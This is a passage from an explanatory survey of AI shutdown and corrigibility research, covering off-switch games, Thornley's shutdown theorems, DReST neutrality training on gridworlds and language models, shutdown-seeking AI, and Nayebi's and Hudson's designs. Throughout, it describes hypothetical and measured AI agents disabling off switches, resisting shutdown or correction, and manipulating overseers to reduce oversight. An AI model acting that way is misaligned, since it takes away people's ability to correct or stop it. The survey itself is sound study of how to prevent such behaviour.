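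One remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer to a rational user. But giving the user more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks before running the code when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the whole number, the assistant does better by running one type of code without asking.

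The assistant bypasses the user for the user's own benefit, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues worry that the payoffs may leave out some of what the user cares about. They also leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the robot may not want the human's answer. The off-switch game relies on I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case would turn down free information because it might mislead them. Many people are cautious in this way and might want their machines to be too. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable, and an agent that knows it might update wrongly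 will sometimes do better without the information.

Neth also considers a robot that mishears the answer. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there's a 90% chance that she'll agree, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking gains Rob only 0.5, so it will book without permission if it would confuse "yes" with "no" more than about 1.2% of the time.

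A less certain robot would keep asking even if it misheard the answer much more often. The robot that was 60% sure in the first example would stop asking only if it misheard more than about 43% of the time. Neth is therefore right that deference isn't guaranteed, but it fails mostly in robots that already have little to learn from the answer.

### Mistakes in the robot's model of people

A robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to work out a person's reward function from their behaviour. Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value, but the robot doesn't.

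In 10% of cases, a programmer has also typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both of which are better than 1. The faulty robot is still uncertain and still learns from what the human tells it, but nothing it can learn would change its decision. It takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down. One time in twenty this causes a loss of 50, which is more than the robot could gain in the other nineteen.

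Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes, largely solves the problem. The human asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does anything else. The payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid reaching the point where it would receive the order, it will, and the expected payoff is negative again.

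Russell could reply that the robot should have allowed for the possibility that its formula was wrong. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason about all possible worlds and values. The programmers would have to use shortcuts, and any of these could contain a mistake.

Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a test for such mistakes. The robot obeys the human for a while and checks how well its model predicts the orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous, because it treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human chooses the good one every time, which matches the robot's prediction, but the robot then carries out the bad one itself.

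Carey concludes that people still need a shutdown mechanism that works when the rest of the system is badly wrong. It should be small enough for engineers to verify, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks it could probably be added to Russell's framework, which would make uncertainty one safeguard among several.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a machine which defers in order to learn will stop deferring once it has learned enough. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

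In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting to see whether the human presses the switch. Suppose it could instead disable the switch, study the human until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide for itself. If studying the human reduces the payoff by 1, the robot that was 60% sure has an expected payoff of 6 − 1 = 5. That's less than the 6 it expects from waiting for a human who never errs, but more than the 3.2 it expects if the human errs one time in five. It therefore disables the switch when the human is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could give a robot a reason to do this.

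The result might be harmless if the robot correctly learned what people want. Yudkowsky expects it to learn incorrectly, because somebody has to write the rule that turns observations of people into a goal, and that rule may be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a failed attempt that produces an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. At first it has a reason to keep people around, because it doesn't know the colour, but once it has asked them it has no further use for them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it asks.

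Making the AI's uncertainty about its goal permanent doesn't help, according to the article *updated deference*. If the AI can learn nothing about its goal from what people do, it has no reason to think they would pursue that goal better than it would. It would average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal. The article suggests that the AI needs to believe its conclusions about its goal will be wrong however much it learns, and that people trying to shut it down is a sign of this. Its closest parallel is a puzzle in which Death has correctly predicted which of two cities a traveller will choose, so either choice turns out to be wrong. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a design.

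Russell replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that the paperclip AI is completely certain that people want paperclips, which is false. This could happen only if its makers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He also argued that people might object to the AI disabling the switch to keep observing. It might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it would ask first unless it was certain that observing was harmless. He added that if its final goal were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

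Yudkowsky answered that an AI could stop deferring while still uncertain about its goal, once it expected that further evidence wasn't worth the effort of collecting. He thinks that every rule anyone knows how to state would by then have led it to a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correcting, but if people had made a mistake in the rule, they couldn't correct the AI.

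The blog post concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct. Carey's example suggests that it could, since a single wrong sign made a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. It also shows why Russell's 99.9% isn't very reassuring, because a small mistake in a program can greatly change the result. But Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every rule will go badly wrong, and Russell's point about zero probabilities suggests giving the machine as wide a range of possibilities as it can handle, as a precaution.

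### A request to stop as a warning

Thorstad defends a simpler version of Russell's idea. He argues that when people ask an AI to stop, the request is credible evidence that continuing might be catastrophic. The AI should raise its estimate of that risk, and because a catastrophe would do so much harm, many AIs would then prefer to stop.

Suppose an AI's work is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and the AI puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Carrying on is then worth about 9. People would ask it to stop in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe was coming and in 1% of the cases where it wasn't. If they do ask, Bayes's rule raises the chance of a catastrophe to about 8.3%, and the value of carrying on falls to about −73. The AI stops, even though it still thinks the people are probably wrong.

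The argument is weaker if people stop machines often. If they also asked the AI to stop in half of the harmless cases, a request would raise its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe to only about 0.2%, and the AI would carry on. Thorstad suggests letting people express how strongly they feel, which would help an AI distinguish a real alarm from a routine interruption.

Thorstad thinks that anyone who rejects this argument has to assume that advanced AI will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. This is a much stronger assumption than the claim that AI will sometimes disobey. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but which he doesn't expect to eat him.

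The demand for evidence is fair, but one typing error makes Carey's robot fit the description of a confused AI. The robot tries to do what the human wants, but the error prevents it from understanding a request to stop. Yudkowsky's AI already understands why people want to shut it down, so it would learn nothing new from the request. Thorstad's argument is most convincing for an AI that shares people's fear of catastrophe and thinks they may have noticed something it missed.

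### What deference depends on

The machine has to remain uncertain to keep deferring, and learning reduces its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns how much butter a woman likes in her risotto by watching her choose between pairs of recipes. After 30 comparisons, its estimate of her taste produced the same preferences as her real taste, so it would have little reason to ask her about butter.

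Designers could program the machine to be more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. This safeguard would therefore reduce usefulness most in the machines with the most freedom to act.

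Also, nobody knows where in a neural network's training to add this kind of uncertainty about what people want. Russell replied to Yudkowsky that this is a problem only for deep learning, and that future systems might combine neural networks with parts that engineers can program directly.

A machine also needs a correct model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Somebody might spend a day writing and deleting an article while swearing at the keyboard. A machine that assumed people always do what they want could conclude that this person enjoys deleting articles, and it might become more confident in that mistake over years of watching.

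Finally, the human has to be worth deferring to. Wängberg and colleagues mention millisecond stock trading, where people can't process the data fast enough to make good decisions. Such decisions will become more common as machines get faster and better informed. But even a machine that had learned somebody's preferences perfectly could lack a fact that the person knows, such as that the park is on fire. It would have a reason to stop when the mother blocked the door, unless it could easily check the park itself.

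## Whether an agent can be made neutral about shutdown, or seek it

An agent that defers because it's unsure what people want has less reason to defer as it learns what they want. Some philosophers would rather change the agent's preferences about shutdown, so that it either doesn't care how long it runs or wants only to stop. Utility indifference was an early, similar approach, but it could give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown.

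### Preventing, leaving or causing a shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tried to identify exactly which features of an agent make it interfere with its off switch. His theorems are about agents that know about the switch and can influence its use. They don't cover systems like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which people can shut down whenever they like because it doesn't know that they can and has no way to stop them.

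In his model, an agent can do one of three things with its shutdown button:

- Leave it alone. People then press it with some probability, say 50%.
- Try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability, say to 10%.
- Try to cause a press, which raises it, say to 90%.

For his first theorem, Thornley assumes that these options affect nothing except the chance of a press. He also makes six assumptions about the agent, which in plain words are:

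1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what each action would lead to and choosing on that basis.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
4. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind one becoming more likely and the other less.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
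6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Suppose the delivery robot satisfies all six conditions and would rather stay on than shut down. It treats each option as a gamble between those two outcomes. Tampering makes neither outcome worse in its view, so it prefers the gamble with the best chance of staying on, and it reliably tries to keep the button from being pressed. If it would rather shut down, it reliably tries to get the button pressed. The 2015 theorems covered agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley's robot needn't have a utility function.

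An agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down would escape this theorem. Thornley's second theorem shows why it's hard to make such an agent useful. It also assumes completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. His example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. To be useful, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long.

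Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. It must then prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, because it prefers four to three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long runs are ties. In the other pairs, at least 30, the agent prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

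Tampering usually takes time or effort, but Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would come before the next step. As with the coffee robot, making the agent less patient would make it less willing to tamper but also less useful.

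Thornley uses the theorems' assumptions as a checklist. An agent that is certain not to tamper must violate at least one, so a designer can look for one that a useful agent could do without. Most look indispensable. For example, an agent that violated the second couldn't think even one step ahead. Armstrong's utility indifference violates the first, but Soares and colleagues had already found weaknesses in his approach. The third is the most natural candidate to give up, since developers could try training the agent to dislike tampering.

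### A dog that drops things

Thorstad thinks that a well-behaved agent would violate the third assumption anyway. He gives the example of his dog, who picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop.

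He therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request warns the agent that carrying on may be dangerous. It also changes the agent's options, because preventing anyone from pressing the button now means disobeying that person. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, even if everything that follows is the same.

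This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions. Thornley had also considered agents that dislike tampering, and he gave two reasons for doubting that developers could rely on training them. One is that the aversion might be too narrow. Developers could put an agent where it can block the path to the button, and penalise it until it reliably steps aside. But the agent could still build a decoy button, hide whatever would make people want to press the real one, or get another agent to do the blocking. Even if developers trained against every trick they thought of, they wouldn't know whether the agent had learned to avoid tampering in general or just those tricks.

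The aversion might also be too weak. It could be strong enough for every situation in training but be outweighed when the agent finds an opportunity to achieve far more than ever before. Nobody understands neural networks well enough to measure how strong such an aversion is.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. His comparison with his dog partly supports this, since nobody trains a dog separately to avoid every disgusting thing it might find in the grass. But the comparison holds only if AI systems generalise as well as dogs do, which is the question on which Thorstad disagreed with Krakovna and Kramar.

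But a dog that always drops food when told to may also learn to eat where its owner can't see. Similarly, an agent that prefers to shut down only when asked may foresee the request and prevent it. Thorstad's own definition of the shutdown problem rules out preventing requests, so he needs the agent to respect people's wishes even before they express them.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

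Thornley's own remedy is to give up completeness, which people often seem to violate. Someone choosing between working as a nurse and working as a teacher may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the teaching job pays £100 a year more. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who was exactly indifferent between the two jobs would prefer teaching once it paid £100 more.

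He proposes an agent with *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of the agent, up to its shutdown. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four if both runs were short or both were long. But it would have no preference between any short run and any long one, even if it discovered nothing in one and five facts in the other. All 36 pairs of a short run and a long run would be gaps. The second and third theorems wouldn't apply, because both assume completeness.

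*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option over another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent with POST that can choose exactly how long it runs therefore picks a length at random, then does as well as it can in a run of that length.

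Outside simple models, an agent can usually only change the odds of a long run. According to Cullen and colleagues, Thornley has proved that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. To compare two options, X and Y, the agent works out how good each would be for every possible length of run, *l*, and adds up the results. It chooses X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

This resembles the expected utility formula without the probabilities of the different run lengths. Suppose a robot's work is worth 2 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and the two are equally likely. The robot could spend effort worth 1 to raise the chance of a long run to 90%.

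| | Leave the button alone | Make a long run more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a short run | 2 | 1 |
| Value of a long run | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of a long run | 50% | 90% |
| Expected utility | 6 | 8.2 |
| Sum under Neutrality+ | 12 | 10 |

An expected-utility maximiser interferes with the button because it expects to gain 2.2. The neutral robot doesn't, because interfering makes both runs worse and the robot gives no weight to how it changes the chance of each. Nor would the robot give anything up to bring about its own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person might still go to work every morning but wouldn't buy a bulletproof vest.

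The rule removes only the motive to sacrifice something for a longer run. If the button's casing contains a part that would make the robot's work easier, taking it improves both the short run and the long one, so the neutral robot takes it. Utility indifference has the same weakness. The rule also applies only when both options leave some chance of every length of run, so it doesn't stop an agent from taking an action that makes early shutdown completely impossible, although few real-world actions would do that.

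### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley and his co-authors train agents this way with a reward called DReST (*Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*). *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trials, on simple agents in gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues then tested whether neural networks trained with DReST would stay neutral in gridworlds not used in training.

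In one of these gridworlds, the agent shuts down after two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a shutdown-delay button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to press the button every time.

With DReST, the agent plays the same gridworld 32 times in a row. It earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often, and it can't see or remember its earlier choices. A coin of value *c* earns it

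reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 for the gridworld agents. Dividing by *m* makes the coin worth 2 in a short run as rewarding as the coin worth 4 in a long one.

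Suppose the agent starts with two long runs. The formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses a third, and by about 1.11 if it chooses a short one. An agent with a memory could alternate, but one without a memory does best by choosing between the two lengths at random with equal probability, and then collecting as much as it can. The earlier paper includes a proof, which Cullen and colleagues restate, that any policy that maximises total reward over the series does both.

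They measure the two parts of this behaviour separately:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l]

Pr(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*, and C is the value of the coins it collects. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an agent that splits its choices evenly and 0 for one that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

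Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them in 200 new gridworlds:

| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected the DReST agents to score higher on Usefulness. The ordinary agents had done better in the gridworlds used for training, so they suspect that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from memorising those gridworlds too closely. The Neutrality scores are good, but an agent can get a similar score with a clear bias. An agent that chooses between two lengths and picks the same one 79% of the time scores about 0.74.

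### Language models and the price of a longer run

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of gridworlds with two coins. On 1,000 test questions, the version with ordinary training always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. The DReST version did this 436 times. The other 564 times, it didn't press the button and took the coin it could reach without doing so.

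Another test, closer to real resistance, used 100 scenarios in which the model could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time, and the DReST version 47%. The drop is weaker evidence of improvement than its size suggests, because a model that had only learned to pick at random between two answers would score about 50%.

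A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this problem with experiments on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on choices whose results were certain, then tested them on 500 questions that involved probabilities. Each question offered a way to make a longer run more likely. As in the table about the robot, interfering raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible length of run.

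| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where interfering was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

After training, both models interfered with shutdown well under half the time, so they were not just answering at random. But a fully neutral agent would never interfere when doing so meant giving something up. These models would almost never interfere if a developer always used their most likely answer, but they would still interfere in roughly a quarter of cases if the developer sampled answers according to their probabilities.

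The researchers also ran control questions in which interfering improved the score for every length of run. The trained Qwen model favoured interfering in these cases, as the theory predicts and as the robot does when it takes the part from the button's casing. Llama had become reluctant to interfere even then. That mistake might be welcome in a system with an off switch, but it suggests that Llama had learned a somewhat different rule from the theory's.

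Neither model had to resist a real shutdown, and all the tasks were short. Another problem is subsystems, which utility indifference failed to solve in 2015. A defender of the proposal, commenting on the revised version, conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid creating new agents that resist shutdown. But the commenter argued that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, while creating a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a whole new training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to keep its efforts secret, so people would probably notice them.

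Cullen and colleagues see POST as a backstop. If training gives an agent bad preferences about what to do in a run, people could still switch it off. This works only if neutrality is easier to train than good preferences, or than the aversion to tampering that Thornley distrusts. Thornley thinks it is, because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted but would struggle to recognise every kind of tampering. He also expects neutrality to carry over better to new situations because it is a simple rule. Both reasons are sensible, but Cullen and colleagues haven't yet compared neutrality with the alternatives.

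### What neutrality loses

The Usefulness score doesn't measure the main drawback of a neutral agent. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a run of two steps, or press a button and collect three coins in a run of five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects three, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Both score 1 because each collects every coin available in the run it chose, but the neutral agent collects a third fewer coins on average.

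Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and notes that there is no limit to how many coins the agent could lose. If the longer run offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50. With more possible lengths, it could lose a larger share. If there were ten lengths, with nearly all the coins at the end of the longest, it would collect only about a tenth of them on average.

He compares the neutral agent to someone who uses a bad argument to avoid paying taxes. The person reasons that the government will either jail him or not, and that he is better off keeping his money in both cases, so he doesn't pay. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of run but ignores that it could have made the run longer.

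Cullen and colleagues know that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. To do well on total coins, an agent would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in that everyday sense because they behave like ordinary agents that can't influence when they shut down, but nobody has tested this yet.

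His argument is reasonable for a machine whose owner decides how long it runs. If the owner of the delivery robot leaves it on all week, it can deliver a week's parcels without doing anything to stay on. The tax is high in the gridworlds because the agent can get a longer run only by pressing a button itself.

How useful a neutral agent is also depends on what counts as the end of a run. If a flat battery counts, a neutral robot vacuum cleaner won't interrupt its cleaning to recharge, because recharging takes time and only makes the run longer. If only the owner's order counts, a flat battery leaves the robot idle for the rest of the run, so it has the usual reason to recharge. Designers could preserve more of the agent's usefulness by defining shutdown narrowly, but then they would have to teach it to distinguish an order to stop from everything else that might stop it.

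Thorstad's deeper complaint is that people may be accepting the performance loss from neutrality because they have misunderstood the problem. If a model that has learned to respect requests will shut down when asked, neutrality adds little benefit. But developers have to decide before they know whether he is right. Losing a third of its performance wouldn't be worthwhile for a chatbot that can't do much damage, but it could be well worth it for a machine that might cause a catastrophe, provided that neutrality really does let people switch it off.

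### An agent whose only goal is to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose the opposite of Thornley's approach. They would give AIs a very strong preference about shutdown by making it their only final goal. An AI like this would press its own off button if it had access to it, so people would have to block access with an obstacle and remove that obstacle once the AI had done something useful.

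For example, people could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer the AI access in return for completed tasks. If the AI secretly learned to hack, it would use the skill to open the safe and switch itself off, rather than to harm anyone. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire. People could also put shutdown instructions on a website to catch an AI that had found a way onto the internet, or put the button just outside a locked room to catch a robot that got out.

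Locking up a machine that wants to be shut down is an ingenious way to combine containment and motivation. If the machine gets out, it turns itself off instead of staying on the loose as an ordinary dangerous machine would.

Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A programmer could define it as computing use falling below a threshold, and a trainer could reward the AI whenever it pressed a shutdown button. The goal of shutting down also has a natural end, because a machine that has shut down can't keep checking that it succeeded, the way the coffee robot might keep checking the cup. And a machine can't easily believe by mistake that it has shut down permanently, because, as Descartes observed, anything that is thinking can be certain that it exists.

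Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that seeks shutdown has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, and Thornley's first theorem implies the same. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this could happen. An AI that people want to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until somebody turned it off, and one that could hack might use that ability to scare people into doing the same. Either the AI would do harm, or people would have to turn it off so often that it would be useless.

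They reply that such an AI fails safely. It achieves its goal by shutting down, and the developers can improve the next version. The developers could also make misbehaviour a slow route to shutdown by leaving the AI on but cutting its computing power until it could barely function. Suppose drawing the animals properly takes ten hours, while drawing disturbing pictures would make the owner act within one. If the owner then keeps the AI almost off for a day before shutting it down, misbehaving takes 25 hours in total. An AI that aims to shut down as soon as possible would do better to draw the animals.

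This should work well against an AI that is only a nuisance. It's less convincing against one that could keep serious harm going until it was completely off, because its owner would then do best to give in. At least the owner would lose nothing more than the AI's work. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to build effective obstacles for a superintelligent machine, but they don't think anyone could easily prove it.

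They also worry about the safety tax, because if a safe design is much less useful, some companies will build a dangerous one instead. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process and then building AIs with other goals for everyday use. This avoids most of the tax, but the everyday AIs would lack the tripwire.

The proposal also depends on training the AI to want shutdown itself. An AI that learned to care about pressing the button instead might disconnect it, so that it could keep pressing without ever turning off. An AI that wanted to shut down as many times as possible, or only for a while, might first set up defences so that people couldn't turn it off for good. Goldstein and Robinson also mention an AI that regards all its copies, and anything similar to it, as parts of itself. It might try to destroy the world to make sure that every part had shut down. They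 acknowledge that their approach doesn't help much with an AI that fakes good behaviour during tests, or with one whose goals change on their own.

Shutdown-seeking AIs may not be corrigible either, because they have the usual reason to resist having their goals changed. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people don't need to correct such an AI if they can turn it off. That is true if the AI has learned the right idea of shutdown. If it had learned the wrong one, its developers would have to notice before it acted, and turn it off for good rather than try to correct it.

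## Whether deference can be put first among an agent's goals

A shutdown-seeking AI lets people turn it off but may resist having its goals changed. A more ambitious plan is to build an agent that accepts every kind of correction and ranks doing so above its work. The delivery robot would still try to deliver parcels on time, but never if doing so weakened its owner's control. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write such a ranking down, and about whether it would last as the agent learned more and built other agents.

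### A proof about single rewards

The proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can meet all the 2015 requirements is the work of the computer scientist Aran Nayebi. It concerns environments with three features:

1. The agent can shut itself down, after which it earns nothing.
2. It can rewire its rewards, after which every step earns a constant more than twice the highest reward available before.
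3. Some situations are catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores above zero.

If a robot gets a reward of at most 1 per step for doing its job, and its discount factor is 0.9, a lifetime of perfect work is worth 10. If it can rewire itself so that every later step gives a reward of 2.5, rewiring is worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so it rewires itself. Even without that option, it has no reason to stop during a catastrophe, because continuing gives some reward and shutting down gives none.

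Much of the problem the theorem identifies follows directly from its assumptions. Rewiring is less attractive to agents like Holtman's, but the third feature is harder to dismiss because people do write rewards like that. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the machine received full reward for every bottle while the company went bankrupt.

### Five objectives in strict order

Nayebi's own design gives the agent five objectives, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The design uses the version of the off-switch game in which the robot and the human each know things the other doesn't, but here the robot can also send messages. The weights in this table are invented.

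| Objective | How the agent scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 400 |
| Access to the switch | Loses up to 1 for changing whether the off switch works | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 if not | 200 |
| Caution | Loses up to 1 for changing what else remains possible | 100 |
| The task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

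These weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions if every side effect that counts takes at least half a point off the agent's score before weighting. An agent that acts without approval loses 800 points on deference, going from +400 to −400. It could gain at most 520 elsewhere (400 on truthfulness, 100 on caution and 20 on the task), so it waits for approval. Lying would lose it 400 points and gain it at most 120, so it doesn't lie to get approval either.

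Developers of language models usually combine obedience, honesty and helpfulness in one learned score. Nayebi objects that this doesn't guarantee that obedience takes priority when the three conflict. Ranking the goals in a strict order does guarantee it, but only for obedience as the formula defines it, so the 2015 complaint about penalties applies here too. For example, the truthfulness objective covers only what the agent says, so a delivery robot that doesn't mention its crashed drones still gets a perfect score for truthfulness.

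The second objective also has a gap, because it penalises any change to the switch, even an improvement. It does so because Nayebi wanted the agent to preserve people's access to the switch rather than maximise it. A robot that finds a loose wire behind its switch would therefore lose points for fixing it. Soares and his colleagues wanted agents to repair such faults, or at least report them.

The agent also needs approval for every action. An owner who has to approve each turn the delivery robot makes will soon do so without looking. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements and still do more harm than good, for example if people approve harmful plans. The proof that people benefit relies on Carey and Everitt's conditions, and so assumes that people reject every plan that looks worse to them than stopping.

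### How far the guarantees reach

A real system would have to learn these objectives, and would learn them slightly wrong. Nayebi puts an upper limit on the chance that such a system misbehaves. With the weights above, an agent that plans perfectly but misjudges its total score by up to 1 point has at most a 16% chance of acting without approval, lying or causing a side effect that counts. If the error is at most 0.1 points, the limit falls to 1.6%.

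Those figures depend on the largest error across all situations, but testers can measure errors only in the situations they try. The CoinRun agent would have passed every test that had the coin at the end of the level. A longer version of the paper describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning task of covering enough data and generalising from it. That's accurate, but the task requires good generalisation, which Krakovna and Kramar doubted and Thorstad expected.

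Over many rounds, the guarantee applies only to agents that hardly care about the future. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain later. With the weights in the table, this condition holds only if the discount factor is below about 0.015, and no choice of weights allows a factor as high as 0.1. An agent with a factor of 0.1 would rather have one coffee today than nine tomorrow. Nayebi also gives a bound on gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent never misbehaves, the bound allows up to a 99.6% chance that this measure passes 0.9 within 100 rounds.

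The design stipulates that when the agent creates another agent, the new one inherits all five objectives word for word. This rules out the unstoppable machinery described in 2015, provided that everything the agent builds counts as an agent and nobody interferes with the copying.

If a hacker overwrites the objectives, no general test can establish whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually finish. Turing showed that no program can solve this for every case. A hacker could make an agent that runs some program in the background and disables its off switch only if the program finishes. A test that could always predict whether such agents would misbehave would solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist.

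This matters less than it may seem, because people can still prove things about particular agents. Nayebi shows that a checker can efficiently test whether an agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. The checker could do this without revealing anything about the agent except whether it passed. But an agent that passed a 1,000-step check might still disable its switch on step 1,001.

Nayebi reports no experiments and grants that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for present language models.

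### Removing the motive to refuse

Nayebi's large weights have to overpower the agent's interest in its task. Hudson tries to leave nothing to overpower. The method described earlier, which Hudson calls the corrigibility transformation, comes down to one formula:

new reward = Q(action, refusing corrections) + δ if the agent accepts corrections

Q is the agent's forecast of its total long-run gain under its original goal, and δ is the small bonus. The agent resembles a chess player whose sponsor pays him for each move as soon as he picks it, based on how much the move should help him win. He plays good chess but gains nothing by keeping the game going.

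This short-sightedness would not be enough by itself. If hiding the off switch helped the original goal, the forecast would be higher for hiding it, and the agent would hide it to raise its immediate score. The forecast therefore has to assume that the agent loses nothing by refusing a correction, which makes hiding the switch a waste of effort. The agent then only has to choose between accepting corrections and refusing them, and since the forecast is the same either way, even a tiny bonus is enough to decide between them.

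The reward's timing also removes a reason for the agent to tamper with its reward function, because the agent is rewarded for choosing an action before that action could alter the function. People can also interrupt an action halfway through without affecting the reward, which the agent has already received.

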